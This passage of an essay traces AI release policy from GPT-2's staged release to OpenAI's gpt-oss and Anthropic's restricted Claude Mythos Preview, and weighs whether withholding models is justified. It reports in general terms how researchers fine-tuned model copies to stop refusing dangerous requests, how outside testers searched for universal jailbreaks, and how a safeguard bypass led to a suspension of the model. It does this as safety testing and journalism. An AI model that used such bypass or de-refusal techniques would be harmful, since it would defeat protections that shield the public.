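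Both practices aim to learn from limited use, but they carry different risks. A developer that opens an API to a thousand testers can shut it the next day, whereas OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-2's weights after publishing them. People who cite GPT-2 as a precedent for a limited API launch are therefore following its caution but using a different method. The post's author doubted that either kind of staging matters much when a model is only slightly better than those already available and the developer tests and monitors it well. The author expected staging to become more important if small advances began to make catastrophic misuse possible, and thought no laboratory was yet doing all the other work properly.

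### The return to open weights

OpenAI continued to publish some models after GPT-2, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, disclosed in a lawsuit and quoted in Willison (2026), chief executive Sam Altman proposed openly releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wanted to do it before Stability AI or another rival did, and thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money.

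OpenAI did not release an open language model for almost three more years. Early in 2025, a Reddit user asked Altman about publishing weights. He replied that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here" and that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority (Willison, 2025). His remark was about OpenAI's general approach to open source, not the nine-month delay of GPT-2. When OpenAI announced its plans that spring, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave the more practical reason that customers wanted models they could adapt and run on their own machines (quoted in Willison, 2025).

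OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, less than a twentieth of what GPT-3's weights took up, so OpenAI's 2020 argument about size no longer applied to models of this kind.

OpenAI released both sizes on the same day instead of in stages, and relied on tests before release. It had told the NTIA in 2024 that anyone assessing an open-weight model should consider how a malicious user might alter it. Its researchers therefore fine-tuned copies of the larger model on specialised biology and cybersecurity data so that they would stop refusing dangerous requests, and measured what the copies could do. Although the researchers used OpenAI's own training tools, the copies did not reach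 the level that the company classes as "High" capability for either biological and chemical risks or cyber risks. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

The researchers also asked whether the release would give people significantly more biological capability than existing open models did. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about the full GPT-2 in November 2019. Under this reasoning, each new release makes the next one easier to justify.

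OpenAI's 2025 tests were much closer to a real attack than anything it had done before announcing GPT-2, but they could cover only the methods its researchers knew. After releasing the models it had tested, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety problems in them.

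## Whether the caution was a mistake

In March 2025, five months before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, a general statement of its principles. It mentions GPT-2 only briefly, citing OpenAI's caution in 2019 as an example of an approach the company has since given up.

### OpenAI's explanation

That approach rested on a belief about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as a person. OpenAI wrote that it once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump from systems that had solved only toy problems to ones that could change the world. On that view, people can learn little about AGI by watching weaker systems in use, and the best they can do is practise by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had handled GPT-2 this way.

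OpenAI now regards AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this basis it argues for iterative deployment, saying that a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing systems is part of safety work.

OpenAI implied that GPT-2 had not deserved so much caution and attributed the excess to a theory it no longer held, but it did not call the 2019 decision a mistake. An earlier version of the passage, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, was blunter. In it, OpenAI called such caution "disproportionate" and said that it "didn't release the model". The current text has "initially didn't release", which allows for the full release in November 2019.

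### Brundage's reply and the 2019 documents

Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left OpenAI, objected publicly within days. Nolan (2025) reported his posts in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage praised most of the statement but said it rewrote the history of GPT-2. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said none of this rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

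The 2019 documents support Brundage about OpenAI's motive. Neither the February announcement nor the May update mentions AGI. OpenAI was worried about near-term misuse, such as spam and fake news. It did suggest in February that GPT-2 might represent the "early beginnings" of the safety concerns it had predicted in its charter. But it expected those concerns to grow over time, which is closer to the gradual view than to the sudden one.

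In May, OpenAI also listed what it had considered before releasing the second version, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human work this took, how soon others might publish a copy, what misuse had appeared and how much demand there was for good uses. These factors all concern GPT-2 and the circumstances of its release, and a company that was only rehearsing for AGI would have had little reason to consider them.

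Still, the staged release was partly a rehearsal. OpenAI hoped in February that its experiment would serve as a case study for later decisions, and Jack Clark spoke at the time of setting a precedent. But people can also rehearse for a danger that grows gradually. Some of the seven people who signed the announcement may privately have expected the danger to arrive suddenly, which cannot be ruled out from public documents. Brundage was one of the seven, so he was defending his own work, much as OpenAI was defending its current practice.

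His claim that the release was incremental is more accurate about what OpenAI did than about what it had announced, since it published no plan for stages until May. "Lessons shared at each step" also overstates what OpenAI shared that month, when it published sample outputs and a simple detector but put off its fuller analysis until August. Outsiders were learning from the smaller models, however. According to a timeline from OpenAI, the developer Adam King launched a website that spring where anyone could try the newly released versions, and Hugging Face discussed the ethics of release and decided against publishing a large GPT-2 model of its own.

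A larger difference is that in 2019 OpenAI withheld its strongest model and learned from weaker ones. Under iterative deployment as OpenAI now describes it, the public uses the current system and the company learns from that use. Brundage is right that the release foreshadowed the later policy, but calling it "100% consistent" with that policy goes too far.

### Who has to prove what

Brundage worried more about future decisions than about the history. He thought the passage set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. If GPT-2 becomes the standard example of overreaction, an employee who proposes delaying a release will first have to explain how it differs from GPT-2.

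The rest of the statement is less one-sided. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might someday limit a dangerous system to trusted users. A company that followed those principles would not wait for overwhelming evidence. But GPT-2 is the statement's only historical example of withholding a model, and a reader would take that example as a warning against too much caution.

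The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, published a similar objection that does not discuss GPT-2. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written in a personal capacity, argues that a company which thinks its product could cause human extinction has to show that it will not. It compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer. Nobody expected GPT-2 to cause extinction, and demanding proof of safety would have been out of proportion to the risk of spam and fake news. How much evidence a developer should need before holding a model back depends on how bad the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it and what people would lose by waiting.

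### Judging the decision without hindsight

Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for present models, with precautions, but rejects the lesson that OpenAI drew from GPT-2. He points out that critics in 2019 wanted the full weights immediately, although the model was a large advance and nobody knew what people would do with it. He says the effect turned out to be "nothing", but OpenAI could not have known this beforehand, and it could not have taken the weights back if the release had proved harmful. "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight," he writes. He adds that when a technology improves exponentially, people who refuse to respond "too early" will respond too late.

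Mowshowitz says the point of iterative deployment is to test a model while the developer can still turn it off, but he is wrong that this happened with GPT-2, because OpenAI could not turn off the versions it had published. He also distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, and thinks a developer can responsibly move much faster with the closed kind, such as an API. GPT-2 was the open kind, so his case for going slowly is stronger than he states.

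Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. GPT-2 was so much larger than its predecessor that experience with the earlier model was a poor guide to how people would use GPT-2.

A simple calculation separates the quality of a decision from its outcome. Withholding a model pays if

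probability of harm × size of harm × share of harm that delay prevents > cost of delay

The following numbers are purely illustrative and do not estimate anything about GPT-2. Suppose that the harm would be 100 units, the delay costs 1 unit in lost research and other benefits, and the delay would prevent 20% of the harm. The probability at which withholding breaks even is

1 ÷ (100 × 0.20) = 0.05, or 5%

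A developer who puts the probability at 10% should therefore withhold the model, since the 2 units of harm it can expect to prevent outweigh the 1 unit lost by delaying. Yet nine times out of ten no harm will come, and the delay will look like a waste. The lack of visible misuse after 2019 is thus weak evidence that OpenAI decided badly, and equally weak evidence that the delay worked.

Now suppose that others can quickly replicate the model, so that the delay would prevent only 2% of the harm. The break-even probability becomes

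1 ÷ (100 × 0.02) = 0.50, or 50%

The same developer, with the same 10% estimate, should now release the model. Two people could agree about the danger of GPT-2 and still disagree about withholding it, because only one of them expected others to replicate it within months. Much of the argument in 2019 was of this kind. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought the staged release was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

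If the precedent in Huyen's second point is worth 0.9 units, the net loss from delay falls to 0.1, and the break-even probability when delay prevents only 2% of the harm drops from 50% to 5%. But a false alarm can also make the public less likely to believe the next warning. If that adds 1 unit to the original loss, the break-even probability doubles to 10% when delay prevents 20% of the harm. When delay prevents only 2%, it reaches 100%, so withholding could never produce a net benefit.

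In these terms, Brundage's complaint is that OpenAI was asking for near-certainty when a 5% chance might be enough. But the same calculation can justify withholding almost anything if people can make up the probability. Someone has to show why it is 5% rather than 0.05%, and Clark later faulted OpenAI for having done too few experiments to say. A short delay was still defensible in February 2019, because it did little harm and nobody had good estimates. The case for continuing it weakened over the summer as copies appeared.

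### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and journalists immediately thought of GPT-2. Three of the seven people who signed OpenAI's 2019 announcement, Clark and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had since co-founded Anthropic. The new model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. Instead, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

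| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | deceptive text in bulk | attacks on software |
| Evidence at the announcement | samples of text and a list of possible misuses | thousands of serious flaws that the model had found |
| Outside access to the strongest version | a demonstration for selected journalists | about 50 organisations, for defensive work |
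| Stated condition for wider release | none | safeguards that block dangerous output |
| How users would get the model | as published weights | through hosted access, which Anthropic can withdraw |

The evidence for Mythos Preview was much stronger. Anthropic reported that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one internal test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's previous model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

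Outsiders could check some of this. Anthropic said that one of the flaws, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found OpenBSD's March fix and traced the surrounding code back 27 years. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl, who said that the AI-written flaw reports they received had recently changed from mostly rubbish to mostly real. The maintainers were describing AI tools in general, so their experience supports the trend more than any claim about this model.

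Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought Anthropic's caution was probably warranted. The Decoder took a similar view because Anthropic had concrete findings, which OpenAI lacked in 2019.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some may already have had them. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. If attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, restricting Mythos Preview prevents less harm, just as withholding GPT-2 prevented less harm once others had copied it.

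But the time Anthropic gained had a more definite use, because once a partner repairs a flaw and users install the repair, attackers cannot exploit that flaw with any model. The nearest equivalent for GPT-2 was a better detector, and OpenAI judged its best one too unreliable to use alone. The benefit still depends on how fast people can work, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing all the flaws the model found.

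### "Scare, hype, release"

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, was undecided in April. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he argued that the public was at the mercy of individual chief executives, whether or not Mythos was as frightening as it sounded. He repeated a friend's remark that nobody could tell real concern from fear used as marketing, and concluded that governments should oversee releases.

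Two months later, Marcus had made up his mind. By then Anthropic had put a similar model on general sale, and Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed to the names on the GPT-2 announcement and accused the Amodeis and Clark of "running literally the same play for seven years", which he summed up as "scare, hype, release".

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. On 9 June it launched a newer model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went only to approved partners. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards in place, went on sale to everyone. Separate AI classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions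 and would sometimes affect harmless requests. Outside testers, who were offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of uses. They found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

These are more than token guardrails, and the launch broadly followed Anthropic's April announcement that it wanted to offer models of this class to all users once it had suitable safeguards. But one detail favours Marcus. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it said that its safeguards were ready. It later said that it had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch, but this does not explain the change within a week.

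Marcus's three steps also fit both a publicity stunt and an honest staged release, because both begin with a warning and end with the product on sale. In 2025 Marcus had told Nolan that OpenAI's statement, which argued for releasing models, was a way to hype AGI. A company can profit from a true warning, so better evidence of bad faith would be internal messages showing that staff did not believe the warning, or a restriction that ended before anyone had used the extra time. The partners had used that time to find thousands of flaws.

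Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or the other new model, because it had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. OpenAI could not have done this with GPT-2 once it had published the model's weights. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government had lifted the order and the company had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

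The order also put Anthropic on the other side of the argument about proof. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that one narrow bypass was not enough reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would practically stop new releases. This objection is consistent with its caution in April if the safeguards had reduced the risk to that of models already on sale. Anthropic said they had, and its later tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

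Clark defended Anthropic's habit of warning about its own products. In April he said that Mythos would not be the last model of its kind, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). In a June interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, he argued that the technology industry had typically told only optimistic stories about what it builds, and that social media had shown this does not work. He said that speculation about AI's cybersecurity abilities had once seemed odd, but that those abilities had now arrived. OpenAI's warnings about misuse were still largely speculative when he helped announce GPT-2.
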